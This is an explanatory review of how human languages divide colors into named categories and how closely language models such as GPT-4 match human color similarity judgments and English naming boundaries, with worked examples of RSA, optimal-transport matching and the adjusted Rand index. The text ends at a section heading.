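# Do Language Models Divide Colors the Way Human Languages Do?

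## How do people divide up color, and how is it measured?

Color naming means sorting a continuous range of colors under a small number of words. English speakers cover most of the range with eleven: black, white, gray, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, purple, pink and orange. Speakers of other languages use fewer words or more, and they do not all draw the boundaries in the same places, although they agree far more often than they would by chance. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also produce color words, so researchers can run the same tests on them. They give a model a color as a code (#1E90FF), a word ("teal") or an image of a plain patch. Then they ask for its name, or ask how alike two colors are, and compare the answers with people's.

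Color is well suited to comparing language models with people because naming data exist for well over a hundred human languages, every color has coordinates, and a model trained only on text has had no visual input. If such a model sorts colors the way people do, it learned the pattern from words. Testing this requires knowing how people sort colors and how much of that pattern holds across languages.

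### Coordinates for colors

A color space is a set of coordinates for colors. Screens use RGB, three numbers from 0 to 255 that set how strongly the red, green and blue parts of each pixel light up. A hex code is the same three numbers written in base sixteen, so #FF8000 means red 255, green 128 and blue 0, an orange. HSV converts the RGB numbers to a hue, a saturation and a "value", which is roughly brightness. The hue is an angle on a circle, with red at 0°, yellow at 60°, green at 120°, cyan at 180°, blue at 240° and magenta at 300°.

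These systems describe what a screen puts out, and they are poor guides to what people see. The step from yellow (255, 255, 0) to green (0, 255, 0) and the step from cyan (0, 255, 255) to blue (0, 0, 255) each switch one channel fully off and cover 60° of the hue circle. Yet the step from cyan to blue looks far larger, partly because cyan is very light and pure blue is dark. In HSV, both have the same full brightness.

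The International Commission on Illumination (CIE) built another space, CIELAB, so that distance would roughly track perceived difference. Its L* coordinate gives lightness from 0 to 100, a* runs from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. Distance from the gray axis in the middle is chroma, or colorfulness, and the direction away from that axis is hue. The plain distance between two colors is

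ΔE = √(ΔL*² + Δa*² + Δb*²)

Yellow, at about (97, −22, 94), and green, at (88, −86, 83), are 66 units apart. Cyan (91, −48, −14) and blue (32, 79, −108) are 169 apart. These distances are approximate because the formula works best for small differences, but a test that treated them as equal would be very inaccurate.

### Chips, names and maps

Most naming studies use Munsell chips, standard color samples ordered by hue, lightness and chroma. In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), the anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay studied 20 languages with 320 colored chips (40 hues at eight levels of lightness, each as colorful as the system allowed) and nine more from black to white. According to Kay and Cook's *World Color Survey*, an interviewer first questioned each speaker, with the chips out of sight, to find the language's basic color terms, the smallest set of simple words with which the speaker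 could name any color. In English these include "red" but not "crimson", which is a kind of red, "light red", which is two words, or "blond", which applies to little besides hair and wood. For each term, the speaker then marked every chip on the full palette that the word could cover and picked out the best example.

Berlin and Kay concluded that all languages draw their basic color terms from the same eleven categories and acquire them in a partly fixed order. In a language with two terms, one word covers white, red and yellow, and the other covers black, green and blue. As a language gains terms, the warm colors separate from white, then green, yellow and blue get their own words, then brown, and finally purple, pink, orange and gray. Later work has revised the details of this sequence but kept its outline.

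Anthropologists immediately objected to the sample. Seventeen of the 20 languages were written languages of industrialized societies, most were represented by a single informant, and all the informants lived around San Francisco and spoke English. The World Color Survey was set up to address these objections. Starting in the late 1970s, missionary linguists collected color names in the field from speakers of 110 unwritten languages, with an average of 24 speakers per language, and sought monolingual speakers where possible. They showed each speaker 330 color chips one at a time, in the same scrambled order, and asked for a short name for each.

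The change of procedure matters because a speaker marking an acetate sheet sees all of a chip's neighbors and can put the chip under two terms or none. A speaker naming single chips has to settle on a word without seeing the neighbors. Anyone testing a model faces the same choice of procedure, since asking "which of these colors are green?" could well produce different boundaries between colors than asking "what do you call this color?"

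Researchers can use the answers to draw a naming map. The map is a grid of the chips, with hue running across and lightness running down, and each chip is labeled with the name that most speakers gave it. A naming boundary is a line on this map where the name changes.

Such a map doesn't show how many speakers disagreed. In *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people at a university in Almaty to name 18 shades of red, yellow and green in their own words, in Kazakh, Russian or English. One strong red was called "red" in 94% of answers, but a strong yellow of medium intensity was called "yellow" in only 20%. These figures need care because they come from a small convenience sample filling in an online form. They also measure agreement with the label the researchers had attached to each shade, so a "yellow" that everyone called brown would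 score zero. Scoring a model's answers against such labels has the same problem when the aim is to match people's own answers.

In some communities, few colors have a name that most speakers share. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, found that Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania left many color samples unnamed and agreed little on names for the rest. But when the researchers looked at how individual Hadza used their words, they found rudimentary versions of the categories familiar from other languages, spread across the community.

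### Universalists and relativists

Results like these contributed to a long debate about where color categories come from. Universalists hold that something all people share, most likely the visual system, provides a few reference colors (usually black, white, red, yellow, green and blue). In their view, languages differ mainly in how many of these colors get a separate word. Relativists hold that categories are conventions that a community passes down, subject to loose constraints. One constraint is that a word covers a connected region of color, so no language should have a word for yellow and blue that excludes the green between them.

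The relativists had a fair complaint about method. Berlin and Kay had judged by eye that categories from different languages cluster, and people see clusters in random dots too. The anthropologist John Lucy added that an investigator who decides which color a foreign word "counts as" has already put the universals in. Kay and Regier (2003), in *Resolving the question of color naming universals*, therefore replaced the eye with a calculation on the World Color Survey data. They converted the chips to CIELAB, because Munsell coordinates have no usable measure of distance. For each speaker they averaged the positions of all the chips that he or she had given a certain name, then averaged over speakers, and so reduced every color term in every language to a single point. Their measure of scatter was

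D = Σ min distance(c, c*)

where c is a term in one language, c* ranges over the terms of another language, and the sum runs over all terms and all pairs of languages. A low D means that most terms have a close counterpart elsewhere.

Any sensible set of color categories will be spread over color space, and that alone produces some matching between languages. To create a baseline, Kay and Regier rotated all of a language's points around the hue circle by the same random angle, using a different angle for each language. This kept the spacing within each language but removed any agreement between languages about where the categories sit. They did this 1,000 times, and the real D was lower than in every rotated version. A similar test showed that the unwritten languages were also closer to Berlin and Kay's 20 languages than chance would predict. On average, 153 speakers' category centers fell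 on each chip at the center of one of the eleven English terms, compared with 61 on each of the other chips.

That settles the question of clustering, as far as statistics can, but it leaves boundaries open, because the center of a category gives very little information about where it ends. The evidence on boundaries is more mixed. Kay and Cook report an analysis of individual speakers' naming patterns in which the surveyed languages had fewer boundaries than English but tended strongly to put them in the same places. But most of these languages use one word for green and blue, almost all lack separate words for pink and orange, and a few break the general pattern outright. Speakers of the same language also often follow different patterns. Kay and Regier themselves grant that boundaries can vary significantly.

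*Color categories are not universal* (Roberson, Davies and Davidoff, 2000) presents the best-known case for relativism, the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea, whose language has five basic color terms. When Berinmo speakers see a color and have to pick it out of a pair a moment later, they do better if a Berinmo category boundary separates the two colors, but not if an English one does. English speakers show the reverse. This is good evidence that color words affect performance on this task, but they may not affect vision, since the task relies on memory. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* attributes such results to people using a color's category to fill in an uncertain memory of it.

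*Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* reports general agreement that color categories are neither entirely biological nor entirely cultural. Researchers still disagree about more specific questions.

Researchers disagree about the origin of color categories. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* lists songbirds, chicks, goldfish and non-human primates among the animals that have shown apparently stable color boundaries, and some studies of infants report categories for red, yellow, green, blue and purple. *The origin of color categories* (Garside, Chang and colleagues, 2024) casts doubt on the animal evidence. In more than 209,000 trials, four macaques saw a color and, after a brief delay, had to find it among four options. A standard analysis of the errors seemed to show that the monkeys shared two categories, centered on a peach and a teal. But that result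 can come from either real categories or unevenly spaced test colors. An animal with a category will mistake a color far from the center for one nearer the center more often than the reverse. If the supposedly evenly spaced test colors are too close together in some region, the animal will confuse neighboring colors there equally in both directions. The monkeys' errors fit uneven spacing, while human errors, analyzed the same way, showed both effects.

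Monkeys with nearly human eyes order colors along the hue circle but do not share categories, which suggests that the human consensus comes from language or some other cognitive difference. Only four animals were tested, but one had its own category for pea green, so the method can detect a category when there is one. Infants are a weaker counterexample than they seem because, as Garside and colleagues point out, those tested were already several months old and had lived among people. The study's test colors came from CIELUV, which the CIE designed for even spacing, as it did CIELAB, but the spacing was uneven enough to mimic categories. A study that uses such a space in place of human judgments inherits its errors.

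The other dispute is whether color words affect perception itself. A much-cited experiment had found that Greek speakers, who have separate basic words for light and dark blue, showed a distinctive brain response to a change between the two within about a fifth of a second, before attention is involved. *Cognition does not automatically influence perception* (Martinovic, Delov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with speakers of Russian, which makes the same distinction, and found no difference between blues and greens. The data were about three times more likely if no such difference exists than if one does. In this and two further experiments, the response depended on contrast, especially in lightness, regardless of the colors' names. These results remove some of the strongest evidence for an early, automatic effect of language, but the evidence for effects on slower tasks that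 involve attention still stands.

In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) look to ease of learning and efficient communication to explain why so many languages have similar color systems.

### What looks alike and what shares a name

Much of this evidence mixes color geometry with naming boundaries, which a test of a model has to keep separate. Color geometry is how similar colors look to one another. A naming boundary is where the word for a color changes. A boundary can fall between two colors that look almost the same, and one word can cover colors that look quite different.

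Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues describe a clear case, the Himba of north-west Namibia, in *Categorical Color Perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search*. The Himba word *burou* covers blues and some of the colors English speakers call purple, up to the Munsell hue 7.5P. Beyond that hue the word is *serandu*, which also covers reds. Three chips of equal lightness and chroma show how this differs from English: a blue (7.5PB), a bluish purple (5P) and a reddish purple (10P). Himba speakers call the first two *burou* and the third *serandu*, while English speakers, according to a separate set of naming data, call the first "blue" and the other two "purple". The chips need not look different to the two groups. For both, the bluish purple lies between the other two, but the languages put the boundary on different sides of it.

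Other evidence supports the assumption of a shared geometry. When people sort colors into piles however they like, speakers of languages with five to twelve basic color terms make broadly similar piles, and people who speak the same language differ a good deal among themselves. Color boundaries can also change faster than eyesight could. When researchers tested the Himba in 2004, the Himba used one word for both green and blue. They have since adopted *grine*, a word of European origin, and now divide green from blue where English speakers do.

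Color naming and perceived similarity are not completely separate, but names seem to have only a small effect on similarity. Wakui and colleagues had Himba and British participants find the odd one out among twelve patches, a task too fast for naming each patch to help. At the boundary between green and blue, which both languages have, both groups were about a tenth of a second faster when the odd patch was on the other side of the boundary from the rest. At the boundary between the Himba categories *burou* and *serandu*, Himba participants were 47 milliseconds faster. British participants were 16 milliseconds faster, even though every pair in that test had two different English names. Himba words cannot explain the British gain, so part of the effect probably comes from uneven spacing of the colors, leaving perhaps 30 milliseconds of the Himba gain to be explained by language.

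A model could therefore place teal correctly between green and blue but switch from "green" to "blue" at the wrong point. It could also give each color chip the name most speakers use for it without capturing which greens are close to each other.

### Comparing a model with people

A language model splits its input into short pieces and turns each piece into a long list of numbers, called a vector. A series of processing steps, called layers, then recomputes the vectors, each layer starting from the previous layer's output. The numbers are called activations, and the vector at a given layer is the model's internal representation of the input at that stage. A text-only model learned from text alone, so its input can include a color only as a word or as a string such as #FF8000. A multimodal model learned from both text and images. Many multimodal models are vision-language models, which produce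 text about images and also turn small squares of each image into vectors.

People and models both give names and ratings, so these can be compared directly, but a difference still needs interpreting. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) counted the color names that every tested model used in each of ten languages. The counts were uneven, probably because of unequal training data rather than anything in the languages. Adding a model that was weak in a language also lowered that language's count.

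Internal representations are harder to compare. A model's vector for a color may contain thousands of numbers, and the individual numbers have no counterpart in a person. Researchers usually compare distances between colors instead. They put the distances in a dissimilarity matrix, a table whose rows and columns both list every color and whose cells give the distance between each pair. For people, the distances can come from ratings of how different two colors look. For a model, they come from its vectors, often as one minus the cosine of the angle between them. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, correlates the corresponding cells of the two tables. The tables can use different units because RSA compares only the pattern of relative distances.

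With the three chips from the Himba example, each matrix comes down to three numbers. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Pair | People's ratings | Model A | Model B | English names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue and bluish purple | 5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1 |
| bluish purple and reddish purple | 4 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
| blue and reddish purple | 8 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Correlation with people | | 0.99 | −0.58 | 0.69 |

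Model A's geometry matches people's almost exactly. In Model B, the two colors that people find most different are the closest together, and the correlation is negative. The last column contains no information about appearance, only a 0 where two chips share an English name and a 1 where they do not, yet its correlation is 0.69. (With Himba names it would be 0.28.) A fairly high correlation can therefore come from names alone. Three pairs are far too few to distinguish similarity in appearance from shared names, but the 330 chips of the World Color Survey make 54,285 pairs, and thousands of those join two chips with the same name. For those pairs, a matrix built from names contains only zeros, while people still find some greens much closer together than others.

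## Do models judge the same colors to be similar as people do?

GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, rates the similarity of colors much as people do, even when given only their hex codes. Older models trained on text alone agree with people less closely. Most of the evidence comes from two experiments, and the agreement depends heavily on how the researchers score it.

Both experiments use a method from psychology in which researchers collect a similarity rating for every pair in a set of colors, then study the resulting table. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), a review of ways to study these systems, notes that the method is as easy to use with a model as with a person. It also cites an objection from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who argued that human similarity judgments break the rules of distance, such as the rule that A is as far from B as B is from A.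 Both experiments still treat the ratings as distances.

### Fourteen colors

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, took their human data from Gösta Ekman's 1954 study. Ekman's ratings cover 14 colors, each a single wavelength of light between 434 nanometers (violet) and 674 (red). The researchers converted each wavelength to a hex code, which is only an approximation because a screen cannot produce light of a single wavelength.

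The researchers told the model that people had described pairs of colors by their hex codes, and asked it to rate the similarity of each pair from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (completely similar). The prompt began with three examples of human ratings so that the model would answer with a number. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023 preprint) lists them: two oranges (#ff5700 and #ff9b00) at 0.76, a yellow-green and a green (#b3ff00 and #00ff61) at 0.45, and a red and a blue (#FF0000 and #00b2ff) at 0.02. The researchers averaged ten ratings from the model for each pair. Fourteen colors make 91 pairs, so the three examples revealed very little about the human ratings as a whole.

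GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.84. The older GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 both scored above 0.6, with an average of about 0.69. GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, but Marjieh and colleagues argue that the images were not responsible for the improvement. GPT-4 beat the older models' average by 0.15 on color, and it gained about as much on musical pitch (0.16), taste (0.16) and consonants (0.14), where images should not help. The argument is reasonable but indirect, since images could have improved the color ratings while better text training improved the rest. The older models' average of about 0.69 is therefore a safer estimate of what a model can learn from text alone.

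It is also unclear how good 0.84 is, because the researchers had no measure of how well some people's color ratings predict other people's. They had one for pitch because they gathered new ratings and could check how well one half of their participants predicted the other half. This gave a human ceiling of 0.95, and GPT-4 scored 0.92.

The color ratings are also old and well known, so they may have been in the models' training data. The pitch ratings were new, and GPT-4's ratings correlated even more strongly with them, so a model can reach a high correlation without training on the human ratings. This makes it less likely that the models copied the color ratings, but doesn't rule it out.

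Marjieh and colleagues also mapped GPT-4's ratings by multidimensional scaling, which places similar items close together. They added in-between colors to bring the set to 23, and the map formed the familiar color wheel. This is less impressive than it looks, because the hex codes already covered most of a circle. Wavelengths run along a line from violet to red, but converting them to hex codes had placed them among the pure RGB hues, which form a circle.

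### Replacing the hex codes

To find out what GPT-4 was relying on, the researchers replaced the hex codes with three other kinds of input.

In one version, GPT-4 saw an image of two colored squares side by side, and the correlation fell slightly, to 0.77. A model therefore doesn't have to see the colors during the test to rate them well, though GPT-4 may or may not have learned about color from images during training. The image version was also at a disadvantage, because OpenAI's usage limits allowed only one rating per pair and the prompt contained no examples.

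The score was 0.79 when the prompt gave color names instead of hex codes. An online tool supplied the closest name for each code, such as "electric ultramarine", "bitter lime" and "vivid gamboge", and gave two of the colors the same name, "red". The prompt contained no digits to do arithmetic on, so such arithmetic is not necessary for a high score. However, names as obscure as "guppie green" probably occur mostly in lists that print the hex code next to the name, and a model that had memorized such a list could recover the code and do arithmetic on that.

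The last version removed both codes and standard names. Seventeen British participants looked at the color patches and described them with short tags, rating and adding to each other's tags. GPT-4 then compared the lists of tags. The correlation was 0.53, well above zero but far below the other results. Loose verbal associations therefore carry some of the information about which colors are alike, but they cannot account for all of GPT-4's performance.

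### Ninety-three colors

Fourteen pure hues leave out most of the colors people see, including browns, pinks, grays and pastels. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) used 93 colors and a much larger group of people, 426 with typical color vision and 257 with red-green color blindness. All were native English speakers who took part online.

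To gather these ratings, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (*Is my "red" your "red"?*, 2025) showed participants two colored circles on a gray background for a quarter of a second, then asked them to rate the pair from 0 (most similar) to 7 (most different). Color-blind participants used an equivalent eight-point scale. Everyone rated some pairs twice, and the researchers dropped people whose two sets of answers disagreed too much. They also gave everyone who reported color blindness an online Ishihara test, in which a number is hidden among colored dots, and kept fewer than half of these participants.

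GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the same 0–7 scale and the hex codes, this time without example ratings. The researchers averaged five runs for each model. For comparison, they also calculated the distances between the 93 colors in RGB and in CIELAB. For CIELAB they used CIEDE2000, a revised distance formula that corrects some of the original formula's unevenness.

The researchers first used RSA, correlating the models' tables with people's. They considered this insufficient because RSA assumes that a model's red corresponds to people's red, and because a model can score a high correlation by getting only the broad categories right. So they also removed the labels and tried to match the two sets of colors using only the distances between colors, which should work if both sets have the same pattern of distances.

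### How the matching works

The method is called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. It starts from two dissimilarity matrices, here D for people and D′ for the model, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. A third table, Γ, holds the guesses about which color is which. Its entry Γᵢₖ is the weight given to matching people's color i with the model's color k. The method looks for the Γ that makes this total as small as possible:

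GWD = min over Γ of Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

The sum runs over all i, j, k and l. Suppose i is matched with k, and j with l. If the matches are good, the distance between i and j in people's ratings should be close to the distance between k and l in the model's. The penalty is the squared difference between these distances, multiplied by the weights on both matches.

Ninety-three colors allow more than 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one matches, too many for a computer to try. Kawakita and colleagues ran the search 500 times from random starting points. To make the search easier, they added a term that favors spreading the weights over several candidates, and they varied its strength from run to run. They kept the run with the lowest total, calculated without this term. This doesn't guarantee the best possible match, so a poor result could in principle come from a failed search.

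They put the labels back only after that. The matching rate is the percentage of colors whose largest weight falls on the same color in the other table. Random guessing would get one in 93 right, or 1.08%.

| Compared with color-typical people | Correlation | Colors matched | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 of 93 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 of 93 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 of 93 | 11.8% |
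| RGB | 0.60 | 5 of 93 | 5.4% |
| Color-blind people | 0.57 | 7 of 93 | 7.5% |

GPT-4's similarity judgments correlate with people's only slightly better than the CIELAB formula's do, but its matching rate is far higher than the others'. GPT-3.5 has a lower correlation than CIELAB but matches more colors.

### Why the two scores disagree

Suppose, for example, that people and a model rate the distances among red, orange, blue and cyan as follows. The model's ratings match people's except that red and orange are swapped.

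| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| red and orange | 3 | 3 |
| blue and cyan | 3 | 3 |
| red and blue | 10 | 8 |
| red and cyan | 9 | 7 |
| orange and blue | 8 | 10 |
| orange and cyan | 7 | 9 |

The correlation between the ratings in the two tables is 0.82. Most of it comes from both tables putting the two warm colors close together, the two cool colors close together, and the warm colors far from the cool ones. Kawakita and colleagues correlated the ranks of the ratings instead, which would give 0.53 here.

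Without labels, the method chooses the matching with the lowest penalty. Matching each color with itself leaves four pairs whose distances are off by 2, for a total penalty of 4 × 2² = 16. Matching people's red with the model's orange, and people's orange with the model's red, makes every distance agree, so the penalty is zero. The method therefore chooses this swap, which gets only blue and cyan right, for a matching rate of 50%.

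If the model's rating for the pair red and blue were 9 instead of 8, and its rating for orange and cyan were 8 instead of 9, both ratings would be closer to people's and the correlation would rise to 0.89. But the best unlabelled match would then pair people's red with the model's blue, orange with cyan, blue with orange and cyan with red. All the distances would agree under this match, but every color would be paired with the wrong one, so the matching rate would fall from 50% to zero even though the correlation had risen.

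With 93 colors such accidents are rarer, because each color has 92 distances to identify it. But on a perfectly even color wheel, nobody could tell red from green by the distances alone, since rotating the wheel would leave them all unchanged. Unlabelled matching depends on irregularities, such as a crowded region of similar purples or a yellow that stands apart from its neighbors. GPT-4's ratings evidently share many of people's irregularities. In simulations with correlations of about 0.7, Kawakita and colleagues found matching rates ranging from near-perfect to chance.

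This may also help explain why CIELAB did so badly. CIEDE2000, like the older formula, is meant for small differences, and most pairs drawn from 93 varied colors are far apart. The rating scale may be another reason. People and GPT-4 both answered on a scale that stops at 7, while a formula has no such limit. Rank correlation ignores how the numbers are spaced, but the matching method compares their sizes, so part of GPT-4's lead over the formulas could come from using a rating scale the way people do.

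### What a low matching rate means

Color-blind people match color-typical people on only 7 of the 93 colors, fewer than GPT-3.5 does. A low matching rate therefore means that two sets of ratings differ somewhere that matters for telling the colors apart, but both sets can still be human. Here, color-blind participants rated reddish and greenish colors as much more alike than color-typical participants did.

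Color-blind people's ratings also show some order. When Kawakita and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate groups of 128 color-blind people, an average of 57% of the colors matched between the groups. The average was 3.8% between a color-blind group and a color-typical one. Correlation shows this difference much less clearly. In the examples they report, it was 0.91 between two color-blind groups and 0.66 between a color-blind group and a color-typical one. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with those of color-blind people, but only one color was matched correctly.

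A low rate of correct matches doesn't show how far off the errors were, because matching two similar blues counts as just as wrong as matching blue with yellow. Unlike CIELAB's errors, GPT-3.5's were mostly near misses, in which a color was matched to one of its neighbors.

High matching rates also need careful interpretation. Two groups of 128 color-typical people matched on only 51% of colors on average, while GPT-4 matched the full group of 426 on 91.4%. Noise explains this gap better than the idea that GPT-4 resembles people more than they resemble each other. Each participant rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs (counting each color paired with itself), so only about five people in a group of 128 rated each pair, compared with about sixteen in the full group. The two studies also prepared their tables differently. Even with the smaller groups, the right color was among the top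 five candidates for an average of 94% of colors.

A fair human ceiling for GPT-4's 91.4% would come from comparing two human groups, each as large as the one GPT-4 was tested against, but Kawakita and colleagues did not have enough participants. They also did not match individuals with each other, which they estimate would require more than 4,000 ratings per person. The University of Tokyo, where part of the team works, describes individual matching as the next step. The study therefore compares GPT-4 with an average person, and any single participant might match that average much less well than GPT-4 does.

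### Calculating similarity from a hex code

A hex code is an odd choice for testing color knowledge because it is already a set of coordinates. A model can compare the numbers in #FF0000 and #00B2FF and conclude that the colors are far apart without knowing anything about how red or blue looks.

The three example ratings in the Marjieh prompt can be compared with a similarity score calculated from RGB values. The score is 1 minus the straight-line distance between the two colors, as a fraction of the largest possible distance (442, from black to white).

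| Pair | Human rating | Calculated from RGB |
|---|---|---|
| two oranges | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| yellow-green and green | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| red and blue | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The calculated figures are all slightly too high, but they are in the right order and almost the right distance apart. Three pairs prove little, but they suggest that a crude formula might do well on the other 88. Kawakita and colleagues criticize earlier work for reporting correlations without such a baseline.

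Models do read hex codes this way. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, asked three small open models to describe colors from their codes. The answers for #9B081A included "dark red", "maroon" and "60% red, 3% green, 10% blue", and those percentages are correct to within a point. Other conversions were poor; for example, the same list gave a lightness of 12.7%, when the usual formula gives 32%.

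Simple calculations like these probably don't explain all of the models' agreement with people. Over the 93 colors, RGB distances correlate with people's ratings at only 0.60, so a model that calculated nothing else could not have reached GPT-4's 0.77. GPT-3.5's 0.62 is close enough to 0.60 that it could suggest such a calculation, but its ratings agreed less with the RGB and CIELAB distances than GPT-4's did, which would be unexpected if it were using either formula. GPT-4 also matched people only slightly less well when it saw patches of the 93 colors instead of codes, which again suggests that it wasn't relying only on simple calculations.

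These results rule out two formulas, but a model could be using another. It might convert the code to hue, saturation and lightness, give each a weight, and treat all very different colors as equally different. Marjieh and colleagues repeated their test with CIELAB coordinates instead of hex codes and again got a high correlation and a color wheel. GPT-4 was therefore not relying on one notation, but it could still have been calculating, since CIELAB was designed to make perceived differences easy to calculate.

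On the other hand, a calculation from hex codes gives human-like answers only if it weighs differences between colors much as people do. A hex code doesn't specify how much a change in hue should count relative to a change in lightness, or that a dark yellow looks brown. If GPT-4 gets these right, it has learned something about human color judgments, even if it applies that knowledge to coordinates. But because a model given hex codes could calculate its ratings this way, the ratings alone can't establish that it uses an internal map of colors like a person's.

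### Newer models

The models in both experiments date from 2020 to 2023. No one appears to have repeated either experiment on a leading model from 2025 or 2026, and the most similar recent tests address somewhat different questions.

Yue, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth*, tested eight multimodal models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One task was to rank pairs of colors by their CIEDE2000 difference, and the models were still weak on some of the fine differences. The researchers scored answers against the CIEDE2000 formula rather than human judgments. Kawakita and colleagues' results show that the two can differ considerably, so a model could lose points for agreeing with people. This is a less likely explanation for errors on fine differences, where the formula is most reliable.

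In *ColorBench* (2025), a set of tests using images, OpenAI's o3 scored higher than human evaluators at comparing colors, though people did better on most of the other tasks. The test questions have right answers, so a model could do very well on them and still disagree with people about whether teal is closer to green or to blue.

*Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space* (2025) comes closer to the original experiments, although it used rocks. GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024, rated the similarity of pairs from a set of 360 rock photographs. The researchers then rotated a map of its ratings to fit one they had built from human ratings. The maps agreed closely on how light the rocks were (a correlation of 0.93), and fairly closely on how colorful they were (0.85) and how red or green (0.80). The test used no hex codes, and the rocks could also be compared by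 grain, texture and shininess. But rocks cover a narrow range of colors, and the researchers chose the rotation to make the maps agree.

In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026), Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared the 93-color ratings with the internal representations of 16 image-processing networks. They found that only versions of CLIP, a network that learns to pair images with captions, matched people in fine detail.

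## Do models draw color-name boundaries where English speakers do?

Language models put color-name boundaries in roughly the same places as English speakers do. The two mostly agree on strong, typical colors and agree less on colors that lie between two names. One test compared GPT-4 and a second group of English speakers with the same English-speaker naming map, and GPT-4 matched it less closely than the second group did. No other test made this comparison.

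### The adjusted Rand index

Names cannot be correlated the way similarity ratings can, so researchers need another way to score a naming map. One common choice is the adjusted Rand index, which works on pairs of chips. Two maps agree on a pair if both give the two chips the same name, or if both give them different names. The plain Rand index, R, is the share of pairs on which the maps agree. Even random maps agree on many pairs, so the adjusted index corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

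ARI = (R − R_chance) / (1 − R_chance)

A score of 1 means the two maps group the chips identically, and random maps score about 0. Here is an invented example with six chips running from green to blue.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | ARI with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | green | green | green | blue | blue | blue | |
| Model A | green | green | blue | blue | blue | blue | 0.32 |
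| Model B | green | green | turquoise | turquoise | blue | blue | 0.24 |
| Model C | blue | blue | blue | green | green | green | 1.00 |

Six chips make 15 pairs. People and Model A agree on ten of them. Four pairs share a name in both maps, and six have different names in both, so R is 10/15, or 0.667. Random maps with categories of the same sizes would agree on 0.507 of the pairs on average. Correcting for this chance agreement gives (0.667 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507) = 0.32.

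Model A has an index of only 0.32 even though it gives five of the six chips the name that people give them, so the index is not the percentage of correct names. Model B scores even lower because it adds a third category. Model C gets every name wrong but has a perfect score, because the index compares only how the chips are grouped. Ignoring the names makes the index useful for comparing maps in different languages, but a high score alone doesn't show that a model uses the right words.

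### GPT-4 and the 330 chips

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* follows its similarity experiment with a naming test in English and Russian. GPT-4 first listed 15 basic colors. For each of the 330 World Color Survey chips, each model then received the chip's hex code and the 15 names in shuffled order, with instructions to pick the name that fit best. Each model answered ten times per chip, and its most frequent answer was kept. For comparison, 103 British English speakers viewed the colors on their own screens and chose from the same 15 names, giving about 19 answers per chip.

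To estimate the human ceiling, the researchers compared the British map with older data from Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown's laboratory study of American English. The 51 participants in that study named the chips twice, once in their own words and once from a list of eleven terms.

| Compared with British speakers | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | 0.59 |
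| Laboratory participants, eleven terms | 0.73 |
| Laboratory participants, own words | 0.75 |

GPT-3.5 learned from text alone, so text is enough to produce a good part of the English map. GPT-4 comes closer but still falls short of the laboratory participants. The real gap may be larger, because the two human groups chose from different lists and viewed the chips on different equipment, which probably lowered their agreement with each other.

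The clearest error is GPT-4's overuse of turquoise. It was GPT-4's most frequent answer for 46 chips, but people's for only 15. So on at least 31 chips, nearly a tenth of the set, GPT-4 chose turquoise where people preferred another name, presumably green or blue in most cases. The word itself is a reasonable choice, since it was among the 15 terms that the British participants most often listed as basic colors. Web design may contribute to the overuse, because the standard color names for web pages include turquoise in pale, medium and dark versions, each with its own hex code. Nobody seems to have tested this guess.

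### Hex codes and web pages

GPT-4 named the chips less well when Marjieh and colleagues gave it CIELAB coordinates instead of hex codes, but its similarity ratings held up under the same change. This makes sense because a model can rate how alike (88, −86, 83) and (97, −22, 94) are by comparing the numbers, without knowing what either color is, but to name the first one, it has to know that a strongly negative a* means green.

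Marjieh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 learned its color names largely from hex codes, which are very common in the HTML of web pages. A page might define "dark-green" as #006400, for example, and a model trained on millions of such lines can learn which codes go with which words. CIELAB coordinates rarely appear next to color names. If this is right, part of GPT-4's agreement with people depends on hex notation rather than on a general map of color that works with any coordinates. The researchers add that telling the model to convert the coordinates to hex codes first might help. If it did, the problem would be in the conversion, and the naming itself could be fine.

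Models that learn from web code may do more than memorize particular codes. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Culturally transmitted color categories in LLMs reflect a learning bias*, changed their input colors by amounts too small to see and got the same results, whereas a model that had only memorized a list of codes should have done worse.

### Gemini and Llama

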